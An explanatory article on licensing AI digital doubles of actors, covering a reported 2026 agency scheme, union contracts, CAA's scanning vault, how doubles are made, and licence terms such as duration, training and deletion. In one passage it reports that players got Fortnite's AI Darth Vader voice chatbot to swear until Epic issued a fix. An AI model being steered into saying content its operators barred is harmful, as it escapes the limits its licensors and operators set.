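# Licensing digital doubles of Hollywood actors

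## What was announced in November 2026, and the background to it

A digital double is an AI or computer-generated replica of a real, identifiable performer's face, body or voice. Under a likeness licence, an actor permits certain stated uses of the replica, normally for a fee, and keeps ownership of the likeness. Screen actors have mostly earned their living by performing in person. A double can appear in scenes the actor never played, so the licence sells the use of the actor's likeness rather than their time. Much of the argument about doubles is over how much that use is worth and who controls it.

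In November 2026 a major Hollywood talent agency reportedly announced an arrangement under which actors rent out AI replicas of themselves. The announcement supposedly came on Monday 9 November, the day David Ellison, who heads the film and television company Skydance, is on record telling investors that AI could be "the biggest creative unlock in modern history". A search of news coverage, which did not reach every trade paper, found no statement from the agency and no report that identifies the agency, its partners, the clients taking part or the terms. An announcement may well have been made, but any name or price attached to it is a guess for now.

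Creative Artists Agency (CAA) is a plausible candidate for the 9 November announcement because it already scans its clients and stores the results for them. But other large agencies, including WME and United Talent Agency, have the same kinds of clients and much the same reasons to be interested. CAA's scanning programme is good evidence of how an agency goes about this business, but not of who announced what that day.

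### Ellison's remarks to investors

Skydance has acquired both Paramount and Warner Bros., so Ellison now runs two of the old Hollywood studios, and his plans for AI matter to many actors. He made his remarks about AI on the company's routine third-quarter earnings call for investors. The bigger news that day was the removal of James Gunn and Peter Safran as heads of DC Studios, the company's superhero-film division. Strange (2026) quoted the AI remarks at length in *AI Slop War*.

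Ellison began by comparing AI to the arrival of computer-generated imagery and digital compositing (blending separate images into a single shot) in the early 1990s, the last change on this scale he could think of. He credited those techniques with *Jurassic Park* and *Terminator 2*, and he expects AI to matter more.

Ellison's underlying argument was financial. By Ellison's figures, James Cameron made the first *Terminator* for $4 million in 1983, and a shot-for-shot remake would cost $60 million to $70 million today. That is at least a fifteenfold rise, while US consumer prices a little more than tripled. Ellison argued that hardly anyone will risk $60 million on a first-time filmmaker with an original idea and a lead who, like Arnold Schwarzenegger at the time, is not yet famous, but that studios could afford to take that chance again if AI tools lowered the budget.

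The example of *The Terminator* fits a little oddly with the idea of renting out famous faces, because the film gave a career-making part to Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was not yet a star. A licensed double is presumably worth most when audiences already know the face, and a producer who can cheaply put an established star into a modest film has less reason to gamble on someone new. So cheap visual effects would help unknown actors, but cheap doubles of stars might hurt them.

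Ellison also said that AI is "a tool for artists and will never be a replacement for them", and that in a world of "AI slop" (mass-produced, low-quality generated material) he expects a premium for handcrafted storytelling. In the same remarks, he said AI would reshape the business "significantly". Skydance is developing its own tools, which he said are at an early stage, and he expects them to make content easier to produce and to speed up projects across the company. Strange interpreted these remarks to mean that effects would become cheaper and actors would not be replaced, provided Ellison means what he says. Bradley Russell wrote in GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn* (2026) that it is unclear how far upcoming Skydance projects will use AI, if at all.

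Actors probably have little reason to take comfort from the word "replacement". A promise on an earnings call creates no duty towards performers. The word is also loose enough to exclude licensed doubles. A studio that rents an actor's double, with consent and for a fee, could fairly say that it has replaced nobody, even though neither the actor nor the people who would have worked alongside them spent a day on set.

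Ellison's remarks and the agency's announcement share a date but have no other known connection. The GamesRadar+ account of the call does not mention an agency. The subjects also differ, since Ellison was talking about what a studio spends on production, whereas a likeness licence is something an actor sells, and the studio may well be the buyer.

### Agencies, the union and the studios

A talent agency finds work for performers and negotiates the terms. It does not employ them. It lives on commission, customarily 10 per cent of what a client earns from the work it arranges, so a $200,000 role brings the agency $20,000. In ordinary acting the client's calendar caps both incomes, because nobody can be on two sets at once. A double loosens that cap: a licence can earn money while the actor is filming something else, or has retired, or has died. It is easy to see why agencies would want to build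 this market, and equally easy to see why they object to copies that earn their clients nothing. (Whether the agency takes the usual 10 per cent of a licensing fee, or some other share, depends on its contract with the client.)

SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors and other media performers, bargains for everyone who works under its contracts. Those contracts set scale, which is the minimum pay for a given job, and working conditions for stars and extras alike. An agent then tries to negotiate better terms for an individual client. A famous actor's agent may negotiate a fee many times larger than scale, but most working performers rely heavily on the minimum the union negotiated.

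The union negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies but makes no films itself. The AMPTP seeks one agreement with the union so that each studio does not have to reach its own.

When a studio wants to use a digital double of a well-known actor in a film, two sets of terms can apply. The agent negotiates the price and permitted uses, and the union contract sets rules that the individual deal cannot undercut. Even a detailed announcement of an agency's rental scheme would therefore cover only some of the terms for using a double.

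### Why replicas became a strike issue in 2023

SAG-AFTRA members struck against the AMPTP companies from July to November 2023, and digital replicas were among the central disputes. GZERO Media described a fear that a studio could scan an actor's body once and use the images forever without paying again.

The performers most exposed were background actors, or extras. Extras are paid by the day, usually to appear in a crowd, and audiences seldom notice who they are. A studio with scans of a few hundred people could in principle use them to fill a stadium or a battlefield in one film after another. Extras have little bargaining power because they are easy to replace. Stars have much more, because a star's double is useful only if viewers recognise it. GZERO Media noted that companies had already formed to help bigger names control their likenesses and make money from them.

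The union agreed that studios could use digital replicas of its members if the members consented and received proper compensation. It did not get a ban and, on this evidence, did not insist on one. The detailed contract rules are much more complicated, but the principle had consequences well beyond the extras who had the most reason to worry. It treated a performer's replica as something a studio could legitimately pay to use, which gave agents a price to negotiate.

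### What agencies had already built

CAA was preparing for that trade well before November 2026. In *Hollywood Talent Agency CAA Tests AI Clones*, Yurieff described early trials of CAA Vault, a service that scanned the bodies, faces and voices of some A-list clients to make digital doubles of them. In April 2024 remarks published by Fortune (2024), the CAA executive Alexandra Shannon said the agency was scanning clients and storing the files for them, knowing that the law would take time to catch up. Shannon also saw an opportunity for artists to reach fans "for generations to come", provided that the artists stayed in control.

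A client might store a scan only to have an authorised version in safe keeping before someone else makes an unauthorised one, and never license it. But by November 2025 CAA was openly offering to clone some of the biggest names in film and sport, with each client owning the double and free to license it for future projects (Smith, 2025). Smith visited the Vault for the ABC News report *Rare look at how Hollywood is already harnessing AI* and found two giant orbs made of cameras, lights and screens.

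An agency scheme for renting out doubles would not have been new in November 2026, since CAA had shown one to television cameras a year earlier. The reported announcement would be news only if it involved a named client, a paying customer, a finished production or a published price, and those details are missing.

WME's best-documented move, by contrast, was to opt its clients out of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It told OpenAI in October 2025, after an update to Sora, that the opt-out covered all of its clients. The tool let people upload a video of a person and place that person in generated scenes. Chris Jacquemin, WME's head of digital strategy, wrote to the agency's staff that artists "should have a choice in how they show up in the world", according to the Los Angeles Times. Jacquemin added that the opt-out applied whether or not the owners of the films and characters had opted out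 too. This matters for doubles because a studio may own a character, but the actor who played the part still has a separate interest in their own face, so the studio's permission alone is not enough.

Refusing Sora and licensing a double are compatible positions, and CAA has taken both. On 8 July 2026 it called on Meta to better protect people's likenesses in Muse, the company's new AI image generator, after mounting criticism of the product (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). On 21 November its chief executive, Bryan Lourd, published an essay in *The New York Times* urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses. Lourd argued that existing principles of copyright and licensing should apply to AI, for everyday creators as well as performers (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress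 to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Lawmakers were still debating what the bill would mean for free speech.

Opposing unauthorised doubles is a matter of principle, but it also serves an agency's commercial interest. It is hard to charge for a licence if anyone can make a passable copy without one, so every restriction on unauthorised doubles makes authorised ones easier to sell. Lourd may still be right about the bill, but an agency's campaign against cloning doesn't show that the agency objects to cloning itself.

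### The climate by late 2026

In July 2026, Agence France-Presse reported in The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) that Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using AI in productions more and more openly. Lawyers and deal-makers were also working on the legal terms. At ATF, an Asian television market, Nick Coffman of CAA's film business-affairs staff and the investor Nader Sobhan discussed legal frameworks for uses of AI. Prensario's *ATF 2026* (2026) covered the session under a headline about consent, control, compensation and limits.

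The deal from that November that most resembles the reported agency scheme came from microdramas, a much humbler part of the business that makes serials in very short episodes for viewing on phones. On 21 November, TechCrunch published a story about an actor who had licensed an AI likeness to a microdrama start-up. The summary in gen-ai.news' *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (2026) names no agency, so there is no reason to treat this deal as the missing announcement, but it does outline how such a deal works. The company trains a generative model on the performer's appearance and then produces episodes without the performer on set. The company gets a lot of material quickly and cheaply, and the actor earns income without spending days at work.

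Microdramas already have a large and profitable audience in China, where AI likenesses of performers are increasingly common on screen. It is not yet clear whether Western viewers want the same thing. According to gen-ai.news, several terms that an actor would want settled before signing are also unresolved, including which later uses the original consent covers and whether the actor's share grows if the company turns one scan into hundreds of episodes.

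## What a digital double is and how one is made

People in the film business use "digital double" to mean both the computer model of an actor and the figure that audiences see on screen. An actor who licenses a double usually supplies material for the model, and the customer then uses the model to make the figure.

Legal definitions mostly describe what ends up on screen. California's law on performers' contracts, *AB 2602*, defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The person must not have given the performance, or someone must have materially altered its "fundamental character" afterward. Plain electronic reproduction does not count, so a streaming copy of an old film is not a digital replica of its cast.

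States word the test differently. Under New York's contract law, the test is whether a layperson could readily distinguish the simulation from the real voice or likeness. Murphy (2026), in *Clone Wars*, a set of legal training slides on doubles in advertising, points out that neither state's definition is limited to AI, so a face that artists built by hand in older software can qualify. Murphy also questions whether the definitions cover animation or anything clearly fake, so a recognisable cartoon of an actor may well fall outside them.

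### Synthetic performers, deepfakes and ordinary effects

Tilly Norwood, the best-known AI "actress", is a synthetic performer because the character is not meant to depict a real person. Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch comedian and technologist, developed Norwood through the production company Particle6 and its AI talent studio, Xicoia. The character first appeared in a comedy sketch in July 2025, and by that autumn several talent agents were reportedly interested in signing it, according to Fortune (2025). Van der Velden's team had gone through some 2,000 versions of the character. In July 2026 Particle6 said it had begun developing Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*.

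The film and television agreement that SAG-AFTRA negotiated with the studios in 2026 calls such a character a "Synthetic". The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) defines a Synthetic as a generative-AI asset that creates a clear impression of a human performer, in a role for which the producer has hired no human. To qualify, it must not be recognisable as an identifiable performer or be voiced by a human. If an actor voiced a character like Norwood, it would no longer count as a Synthetic, but it still wouldn't be a double of anyone.

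Viewers may be unable to tell which kind of figure they are watching on screen. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". In his view, the main difference is that a replica comes with a performer who has to consent and be paid.

A deepfake is a fabricated picture or recording of a real person, usually made without permission. An unauthorised deepfake of an actor fits the definition of a digital double, and its maker may use the same software as a studio. *Can AI Replace Actors?*, a Scientific American explainer from the summer of the 2023 strikes, describes one common studio technique as "essentially a sanctioned deepfake", since it differs from the unauthorised kind only in having permission.

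Ordinary effects work starts from footage of the actor's performance. Deep Voodoo, an effects company founded by the creators of *South Park*, used AI to make faces look younger on the television series *Before*. Smith reported that the actors could preview the effect in real time, which the company says helps them make better acting choices. Because the acting is still the actor's own, this is an alteration rather than a double. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide to the union's 2023 contract, lists changes that producers can make without asking the actor again, including cosmetics, wardrobe, noise reduction and pitch.

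Enough alteration can create a new performance. The same guide mentions background actors whose lips an effects team alters so that they seem to speak dialogue, which gives them speaking parts they never played. California's phrase about the "fundamental character" of a performance seems meant to cover such changes, though it leaves a lot of room for argument about where they begin.

### Capturing the face, body and voice

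The traditional way to make a double begins with photogrammetry, which reconstructs a three-dimensional shape from many ordinary photographs. The performer sits in a booth or metal orb while hundreds of cameras take thousands of overlapping pictures. An actor who was scanned this way for a video game in 2022 told Scientific American it was like being in an MRI machine. Someone out of sight suggested facial expressions, scenarios to react to and phrases to say.

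The overlap lets software measure depth. Suppose two identical cameras point in the same direction, a distance *B* apart. A freckle will appear at a slightly different position in each picture. If that shift is *d* pixels, the freckle's distance from the cameras is

*Z* = *fB* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length of the lens, expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, cameras 20 centimetres apart and a shift of 800 pixels, the freckle is 100 centimetres away. A shift of 801 pixels would put it a little over a millimetre closer. The sums are messier for a ring of cameras pointing inwards, but the principle is the same, and software repeats the measurement for a great many points and uses the extra cameras to reduce errors.

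A single neutral expression is of little use for acting, so the booth has to record many expressions. Leading actors need more extensive scans than extras do, and whole bodies need larger rigs. Some systems also record the face as it moves, which is called 4D capture because time is the fourth dimension. This preserves how a smile forms as well as how it looks when finished.

For the voice, the performer records speech in a range of moods. A voice model can then generate speech in the performer's voice from text, or convert another person's speech into that voice while keeping the speaker's timing and emphasis. Using text is more convenient, but a director can guide another speaker's delivery.

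### From stored files to a finished shot

Effects artists can turn the scans into a 3D model and attach it to a virtual skeleton, a step called rigging. A common method for the face is to treat each scanned expression as a set of changes from the neutral one and blend them:

face = neutral + *w*₁(smile − neutral) + *w*₂(frown − neutral) + …

The weights *w* run from 0 to 1. Setting *w*₁ to 0.5 gives half a smile, and changing the weights from frame to frame makes the face move. Artists can record an actor's movements in a motion-capture studio, generate movements by computer, or combine the two. They then light the figure, place it in the scene and give it dialogue.

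This takes skilled people a long time, and a scan can be hard to reuse in a different setting. Chris MacLean, a visual effects supervisor, told Scientific American that an extra scanned in nineteenth-century costume would be hard to move into a future where everyone wears space suits. Generative AI has already made some such changes easier, so his example may be out of date.

In face replacement, another actor or a stunt performer plays the scene, and software puts the licensed face over theirs. Much less has to be simulated than with a complete digital person, because the body, movement and lighting are real.

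A generative video model can also work without the skeleton. Its developers have trained it on large amounts of video. A production can train it further on pictures of one person, or supply reference pictures with a description of the shot. For the short film *Ancestra*, the director Eliza McNitt used a version of Google's Veo 3 trained on pictures of herself as a child. The model produced a newborn McNitt, as Smith reported, so the production did not need a real baby on set.

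### Who gives the performance

A double can look the same on screen whether a human performed the scene or a model generated it. When a human performs it, that person decides when to pause, where to look and how strongly to stress a line, and the double reproduces those choices with someone else's face. Effects companies long preferred to use a human performer. In 2023 Hanno Basse of the effects company Digital Domain told Scientific American that the nuances of an actor's performance were critical to photorealism, even when the face belonged to someone long dead.

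In a generated performance, nobody plays the scene; the production describes what it wants and chooses among the results. A SAG-AFTRA bulletin on video games defines digital replicas partly by their ability to "independently generate new material" that the performer never recorded. *AI dramas need actors* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Chinese platforms now pay people to license their faces for AI-generated dramas, and describes the faces as something like stock assets.

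The distinction affects what a likeness licence is worth. A producer who licenses a face and hires another actor to drive it still has to pay for the acting. If a model generates the performance, the producer saves that cost but gives up an actor who can take direction. Many productions will probably mix the methods, using an actor for close-ups and a model for shots where the double is in the background.

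### What a few pictures can do, and what a scan still adds

In 2023 the computer engineer Jeong Joon Park told Scientific American that no AI model was close to generating a complete, photorealistic moving scene from scratch. But by November 2025, Smith had watched Veo 3 turn a few sentences into elaborate eight-second clips with sound.

Copying a particular person also takes less material than it used to. Microsoft researchers showed in January 2023 that their VALL-E system could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. In April 2024 another Microsoft team presented VASA-1, which turned a single photograph and a speech recording into a convincing video of the person talking. Both systems are old for this field, so current models can probably do at least as much.

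The 2023 union contract for film and television defined its main type of replica as one made with the performer's physical participation, typically a scan. The 2026 agreement extends the same protections to "no scan" replicas because, as the Association of Talent Agents explains, producers can now make a replica from the footage they shoot for the picture itself. A day of ordinary filming can supply enough material.

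Scanning still has advantages. A model that has only one photograph has to fill in the back of the head, the teeth and the way one cheek creases in a laugh, and it will tend to use features typical of the faces it was trained on. Longtime fans of the actor might notice the difference, even if strangers don't. A short clip also provides much less information than a three-hour session for a part that calls for grief or shouting. This may hardly matter for simpler work, such as a picture of someone standing in a coat. Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026) put the saving from AI-generated fashion models on retail websites at 90 per cent or more compared with photo shoots.

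A famous actor already appears in hundreds of hours of high-quality footage, from which a model could learn most of what it would learn from a scan. But studios usually own that footage, so a star's strongest reason to sit for a scan may be to have good source material that no studio controls. A scan adds more technical value for an unknown actor, who has less footage, but the resulting double has fewer customers.

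### CAA Vault

CAA Vault, which CAA started in 2023, is the best-documented attempt by an agency to collect such material. A session takes about three hours and captures the client's movement, range of emotions and vocal inflection in 3D and 4D, according to Smith.

The client owns the scans, but other companies manage them. In May 2024 the trade publication Broadcast reported that CAA had chosen the AI company Veritone as technical launch partner, to take in, organise and store the files. Each participating client was to have a personal vault for storing and sharing them, according to *Veritone Partners With CAA to Guard Famous People's Likenesses Against Unauthorized Deepfakes* (2024). Owning the scans does not by itself determine who may use them, or for how long, once a client has signed a licence.

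*Dead artists will able 'to continue reaching fans for generations to come'* (Royle and Pringle, 2024) reports that CAA's Alexandra Shannon said the agency wanted the service to set a precedent for anyone hoping to work with a client's "digital identity" and to make sure the client was paid. By November 2025 Shannon was comparing the Vault to a bank and arguing that a client who owns these assets has a stronger case against anyone who bypasses them. Her argument is plausible but easy to overstate. A scan can show that an authorised version was available, but whether an unauthorised copy is unlawful depends on the law, and actors had rights in their faces long before scanning began.

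The uses Shannon described to Smith were mostly outside film: appearances in games such as *Call of Duty* and *Fortnite*, and chatbots that could speak to fans in several languages. Scans suit games because the player can often move the camera, so the figure has to look convincing from any angle. Shannon also said, in both years, that customers should not expect a discount for hiring the double instead of the person. An agency has a commercial interest in saying this, and without published prices there is no way to know whether buyers agree.

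The latest detailed account of the Vault comes from Smith's visit. Smith wrote that well-known actors were not handing over their screen performances entirely to AI clones at the time. It is not clear how many clients the agency has scanned, whether Veritone still stores the files, or whether any finished film has used a double from the Vault.

### Borderline cases

Smith reported that the production of a recent music video made Billy Joel's face younger and placed it over a body double. The figure is a digital double of Joel because viewers can identify him and he did not give the physical performance, even though a real person supplied every movement. It is not a digital double of the person underneath, whom nobody is meant to recognise.

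The actor whom Scientific American interviewed about the scanning booth supplied the scans, the voice and many of the movements for a video-game villain. Artists then changed the model until it looked like someone else. The studio had a digital double of the actor in its files, but the villain's face in the finished game was no longer a replica of the actor's. The villain was not a synthetic performer as the union defines the term either, because a living person voiced it.

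A younger version of a living star can be either an altered performance or a digital double. Harrison Ford acted in the flashback of *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*, and effects artists made him look younger, which is an alteration. If a studio had generated the young Ford in scenes he never played, it would have made a double. A new scan is of limited help here because it records the performer's present face, so the younger face has to come from old photographs and film.

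Resemblance is the hardest case because the available tests can give different results. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) treats a character as a replica if its maker created it to resemble an actual performer. California's definition depends on whether people can readily identify the individual, and does not mention purpose. If a producer prompts a model for "a weary detective" and happens to get a famous actor's face, the result could be readily identifiable even though the producer did not set out to copy anyone. A deliberate but poor copy of the actor would meet SAG-AFTRA's test but might not meet California's.

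The 2023 union contract also covers characters assembled from several people. SAG-AFTRA gives the example of a prompt that asks for one performer's eyes, another's nose and a third's mouth. The finished face may not look like any of them, so it would be odd to call it a double of all three. The producer must still bargain for consent with each performer whose feature is recognisably theirs and whose name was used in the prompt. An actor who has seen only the finished film could struggle to prove this, because the best evidence would be the prompt and the reference pictures, which the producer has.

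## What an actor grants in a licence

An actor who licenses a double can make access to the prompts and reference pictures a condition of the deal. The actor and producer can also negotiate almost everything else, including where the double appears, what it says and how long the producer can keep it. If the contract leaves a point out, they are likely to argue about it later, after the producer has spent the money and made the footage.

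No terms are publicly known for the arrangement reported in November 2026. It is unknown who can hire the doubles, for what purposes and at what price, what share the agency keeps, and whether clients approve scripts or finished footage. The territory, duration and any exclusive rights are also unknown, as are the rules on barred content, training AI models, deleting files and using a double after a client's death. Several other deals from 2026 are better documented, although none has a published contract.

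### From enquiry to payment

Suppose a producer wants to use a famous actor's digital double in two scenes of a film. The producer contacts the actor's agent and describes the scenes and how the effects team plans to make the double. The agent checks for clashes with the actor's other commitments and asks whether the actor is interested. If so, the agent and usually a lawyer negotiate the fee and the limits on use, on top of any minimum terms in a union contract. The agent can recommend the deal, but the actor has to agree to it.

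If the actor has scans in storage, whoever manages the files then sends the effects company a copy. Otherwise the actor sits for a scan, or the company works from existing footage. The company generates the shots and shows tests to the producer, and to the actor if the contract provides for that. Because the company works for the producer, the actor has only the say over the footage that the licence gives. The producer edits the scenes into the film, and the actor may get a last look.

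The producer normally pays the actor's fee to the agency, which deducts its commission and passes on the rest. The effects company sends the producer a separate bill, and so does any performer who plays the scene underneath the licensed face. (No star's licence for a double is public in full, so some of this is an inference from how agencies handle ordinary acting jobs.)

The order is different on Chinese platforms that license the faces of ordinary people, who set their terms before any producer has asked for them. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) describes people uploading photographs, verifying their identity, signing an agreement on how customers can use their likeness, and choosing a price and the types of content they will appear in. On two of these platforms, ActID in Shenzhen and New Claw in Chengdu, producers browse catalogues arranged by age, gender and facial features,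 according to MIA Market. AI then animates the chosen face and can turn it into several characters.

Licensing an ordinary person's face for a single short video can cost about 100 yuan ($15), and some listings for professional actors reach 10,000 yuan, according to figures from the state broadcaster CCTV that Li cites. A $15 licence is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so the platform's standard form sets nearly all the terms, and the person pictured has to accept any omissions.

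### Permission to be approached

In April 2026, the Chinese streaming company iQIYI presented an "AI artist library", a catalogue through which creators could find actors for AI productions and open talks with them. People mistook it for a set of licences. *AI角色進劇組，藝人授權分身* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article on AI actors, recounts that press reports described authorisation as granted project by project, with watermarks and a notice in the closing credits. But after the names became public, the studios that manage Zhang Ruoyun, Li Yitong, Chen Zheyuan and Yu Hewei each denied having signed an AI authorisation.

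iQIYI then explained that a place in the library meant only that an artist was willing to discuss AI film and television projects. Each project and role still needed its own agreement. The denials and the explanation can both be true, since an actor can agree to hear offers without licensing anything. 林 does not report whether all four had agreed even to that.

Appearing in a casting directory has never meant that an actor has accepted a part. But a producer using an ordinary directory can't film until the actor turns up, whereas a producer with enough pictures can use a digital double without the actor's involvement, so the only obstacle is the lack of permission. Ofir Lobel, head of content at the microdrama company Shortical, described the technical position bluntly in TheWrap's *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real*: "Everyone's available, at least their AI version." A company representative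 then clarified that Shortical does not plan to license content with an actor's likeness unless the actor has given permission and is collaborating creatively.

A listing also benefits the platform before anyone licenses anything, because famous names attract producers. It would make sense for actors to sign a short agreement that covers which pictures the platform can show and how to withdraw, and states that the listing doesn't permit any use of the double. An actor who sits for a scan has likewise not agreed to appear in anything. Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* (2026) notes that the 2026 US film and television contract treats capturing a face, using the replica and dubbing as separate matters.

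### Licence or sale

Zazoom's *La svolta dell' IA nel calcio* (November 2026) reported that two footballers, Cristian Volpato and Jorginho, had given a US start-up the rights to use their faces and voices in AI applications. Its headline used the Italian verb *cedere*, which can mean to transfer or give up. Blake's *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (2026) called Volpato's deal a licence.

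An actor who licenses a digital double keeps every use that the contract does not grant. In a sale, which lawyers call an assignment, the buyer owns the right to use the double and can sell that right on. The actor might then need the buyer's permission to use their own double.

A contract called a licence can have nearly the same effect as a sale. If an actor grants one company an exclusive, worldwide and permanent licence for every medium, and lets that company pass the rights to others, the actor still formally owns the likeness but has nothing left to license.

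The right to transfer a licence matters particularly when the customer is a start-up, which may fail or be bought by a larger company. If the contract doesn't cover transfers, the actor may find that a company they have never dealt with now has the double among its assets and considers itself bound only by the written limits. A careful licence would require the actor's consent to any transfer and would end if the start-up failed.

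### Project, medium and territory

The safest grant is limited to a named project, and UK producers are moving towards this under a deal that the performers' union Equity announced on 17 November 2026. Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, describes it as a collective agreement for film and television. According to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026), contracts will now make clear that a producer's permission to use an actor's digital replica is for a specific project and is not "blanket consent".

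If a licence names no project, the producer can argue that it covers the sequel, the trailer, the video game and the theme-park ride. A licence that names a project can still be vague. For example, "the film and related promotion" might include a soft-drink advertisement with the film's logo in the corner.

One way to avoid the problem is to license a fixed number of titles. In June 2026 the Brazilian footballer Neymar licensed his likeness for a 16-title series of AI-made microdramas on FlareFlow, a platform owned by COL Group. The first six were due on 19 June, on FlareFlow worldwide and on Xiaohongshu in China, according to StreamingMeme's *Soccer star Neymar Jr. licenses likeness for 16-title AI microdrama franchise* (2026). Anyone can check whether a company has made a seventeenth title, but it is harder to say whether a re-edited version with new scenes counts as one, so the contract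 has to define a title.

The medium matters because a game, unlike a film, may never be finished. In July 2026 Joey Wang, who became famous in the 1987 film *A Chinese Ghost Story*, licensed a likeness of herself in her 20s and 30s to a video-game company (The World of Chinese, 2026). 林 adds that the game may include her as a computer-controlled character and as a costume or appearance for players. An actor who expected to approve a few animated scenes could find their likeness in a game for years, with players controlling what it does.

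Wang's deal also specifies an age, as does that of the Hong Kong actor Ng Kai-wah, who said he had licensed the likeness of his 20-year-old self for an AI film. If a licence grants "the actor's likeness" without specifying an age, the customer may reasonably think it covers every age. An actor might be happy to appear as a 25-year-old in a fantasy game but want to keep their present-day face for paid work. 林 notes that the fees, territories and durations of both deals are undisclosed.

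Territory is the set of countries where the customer can use the result. It matters more for advertising than for a film that will stream everywhere, because an actor may represent one phone company in Japan and its competitor in Britain. Without a territorial limit, the advertisement made for Japan can also appear in Britain and put the actor in breach of the deal with the competitor.

A licence needs a separate term for which languages the double may speak, because a double can speak languages the actor can't. At a Hong Kong event in April 2025, a double of the actor Eric Tsang answered questions in several languages, including Cantonese and Japanese. An actor who allows worldwide distribution may assume that local voice actors will do the dubbing, while the producer assumes that the double will.

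### Duration and exclusivity

A licence for a film needs one duration for generating footage and another for showing the finished film. A producer could reasonably accept twelve months for the first but will probably want the second to last forever, since nobody finances a film that has to be withdrawn after five years.

If the contract gives the duration only as "five years", the actor may think that the film must come off streaming services after that, while the producer thinks that only new footage has to stop. If the contract sets no duration, the producer may keep making new scenes with the actor's likeness for years, even after the actor has licensed it to someone else for far more money.

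Exclusivity means that the actor can't license the double to anyone else, either at all or within some category such as car advertisements or science fiction. Customers want it because a double can appear in any number of productions at once, so a producer's film could otherwise come out in the same week as several others with the same synthetic face. If the contract doesn't mention exclusivity, the actor is probably free to make other deals, but a customer may claim that both sides understood the licence to be exclusive.

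An exclusive licence should cost more than a non-exclusive one, and the fees the actor gives up set a rough minimum. If four car companies would each pay $50,000 for a year's use of a double in advertisements, an actor who gives one of them exclusivity loses the other three fees and would have to charge at least $200,000 to be no worse off. The actor also needs to know whether the exclusivity clause covers only the double. A badly drafted exclusive licence for "the actor's likeness in science fiction" might stop the actor from taking an ordinary part in a science-fiction film, because performing in person also uses the actor's likeness.

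### Approval and barred content

An actor on a film set can object to a line before saying it, but an actor whose digital double will perform the line needs a contractual right to object. Script approval lets the actor refuse scenes before anyone generates them. It offers limited protection unless the actor can also review the finished scenes, because a producer can pair the approved words with different images and alter a generated performance until release.

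Producers have good reason to resist giving an actor a veto over the final cut. An actor who changes their mind a week before release could delay a film that cost $100 million and demand more money. A workable compromise would limit approval to the scenes with the double, list the grounds for objecting and set a deadline for replies. Without any approval right, the actor may not see the performance until the film is released.

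If the licence lists barred content, there are fewer things to approve. Nudity, sex scenes, political messages and product endorsements are obvious candidates. Endorsements need the most detail, because an actor may be willing to let a double play a villain but not recommend a loan company. 林 argues that before a double speaks for a product, the producer should at least confirm that the person it depicts accepts that product, role, language version and broadcast period.

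A chatbot or a talking game character has no script to approve. In May 2025 the video game *Fortnite* let players talk to an AI Darth Vader, which used a replica of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the previous year, and his family had agreed to the use. Players soon got the character to swear, and the game's maker, Epic Games, had to issue a fix. Libnanews also uses Darth Vader as an example of the limits of an authorisation. The family could approve the voice and the character, but nobody could read in advance everything Vader would say.

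For interactive doubles, a licence has to cover behaviour. The toy company Hasbro began offering something like this for its fictional characters in June 2026. Its partners can use a character's personality, backstory, voice and safety limits for the length of a pilot. An actor could ask for similar terms, with a list of subjects the double must avoid, regular access to records of its conversations and a way to have it switched off quickly.

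### Training and deletion

Permission to train a model on an actor's face or voice for one film is quite different from permission to use the scans to train a developer's general-purpose model. The developer could then use what it learns from the actor's expressions to improve everyone's doubles, as well as synthetic performers that compete with the actor for parts.

If the licence does not mention training, the developer can argue that training was necessary to make the double and that nothing requires it to delete the trained model. The actor can argue that the licence covered a film, not a product. A clear term would name the model, confine it to the project and prohibit any other training, including on footage of the double. That last prohibition is easy to forget, but a company that deletes every scan could still train a new model on an hour of generated footage.

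A deletion clause covers the scans, voice recordings, trained models, unused shots, backups and subcontractors' copies that remain when the work ends. Without one, a producer may have no duty to destroy the double even when it has no right to use it. The files could then stay on a server for years, where a future owner or a thief could get them. The producer will usually want an exception for the finished film, and perhaps for the project files needed to repair a shot or prepare a new format. 林 recommends settling in advance who will stop the use of the accounts, models and source material. That seems sensible, because a duty shared by a producer, an effects company and a software supplier can easily be neglected.

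### Death and commission

If an actor dies and the licence does not mention death, the producer will probably say the permission continues, and the heirs may say it has lapsed. State laws differ on this. The licence can avoid much of the dispute by naming a person to make decisions, listing the uses that may continue and setting an end date. Permission to finish a film the actor had already started is much easier to grant than permission to make new ones for thirty years. An actor who trusts a spouse or child with the money but not with the choice of scripts can name a different person for each.

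The agency's commission depends on both its percentage and the amount that percentage applies to. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 for a double and the company that stores the scans takes 20 per cent. A 10 per cent commission on the full fee is $10,000, which leaves the actor $70,000. If the agency takes its 10 per cent after the storage charge, it gets $8,000 and the actor gets $72,000.

The contract should also cover what happens when the actor changes agents. A double can earn fees for decades after one negotiation, so an old agency may claim commission on renewals that a new agency arranged, and the actor could owe both. An agency also has a conflict of interest if it charges for storing scans or owns part of the company that does, because it then has a reason to recommend a double when the client might do better by taking the part in person.

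### Callandor and the microdrama licence

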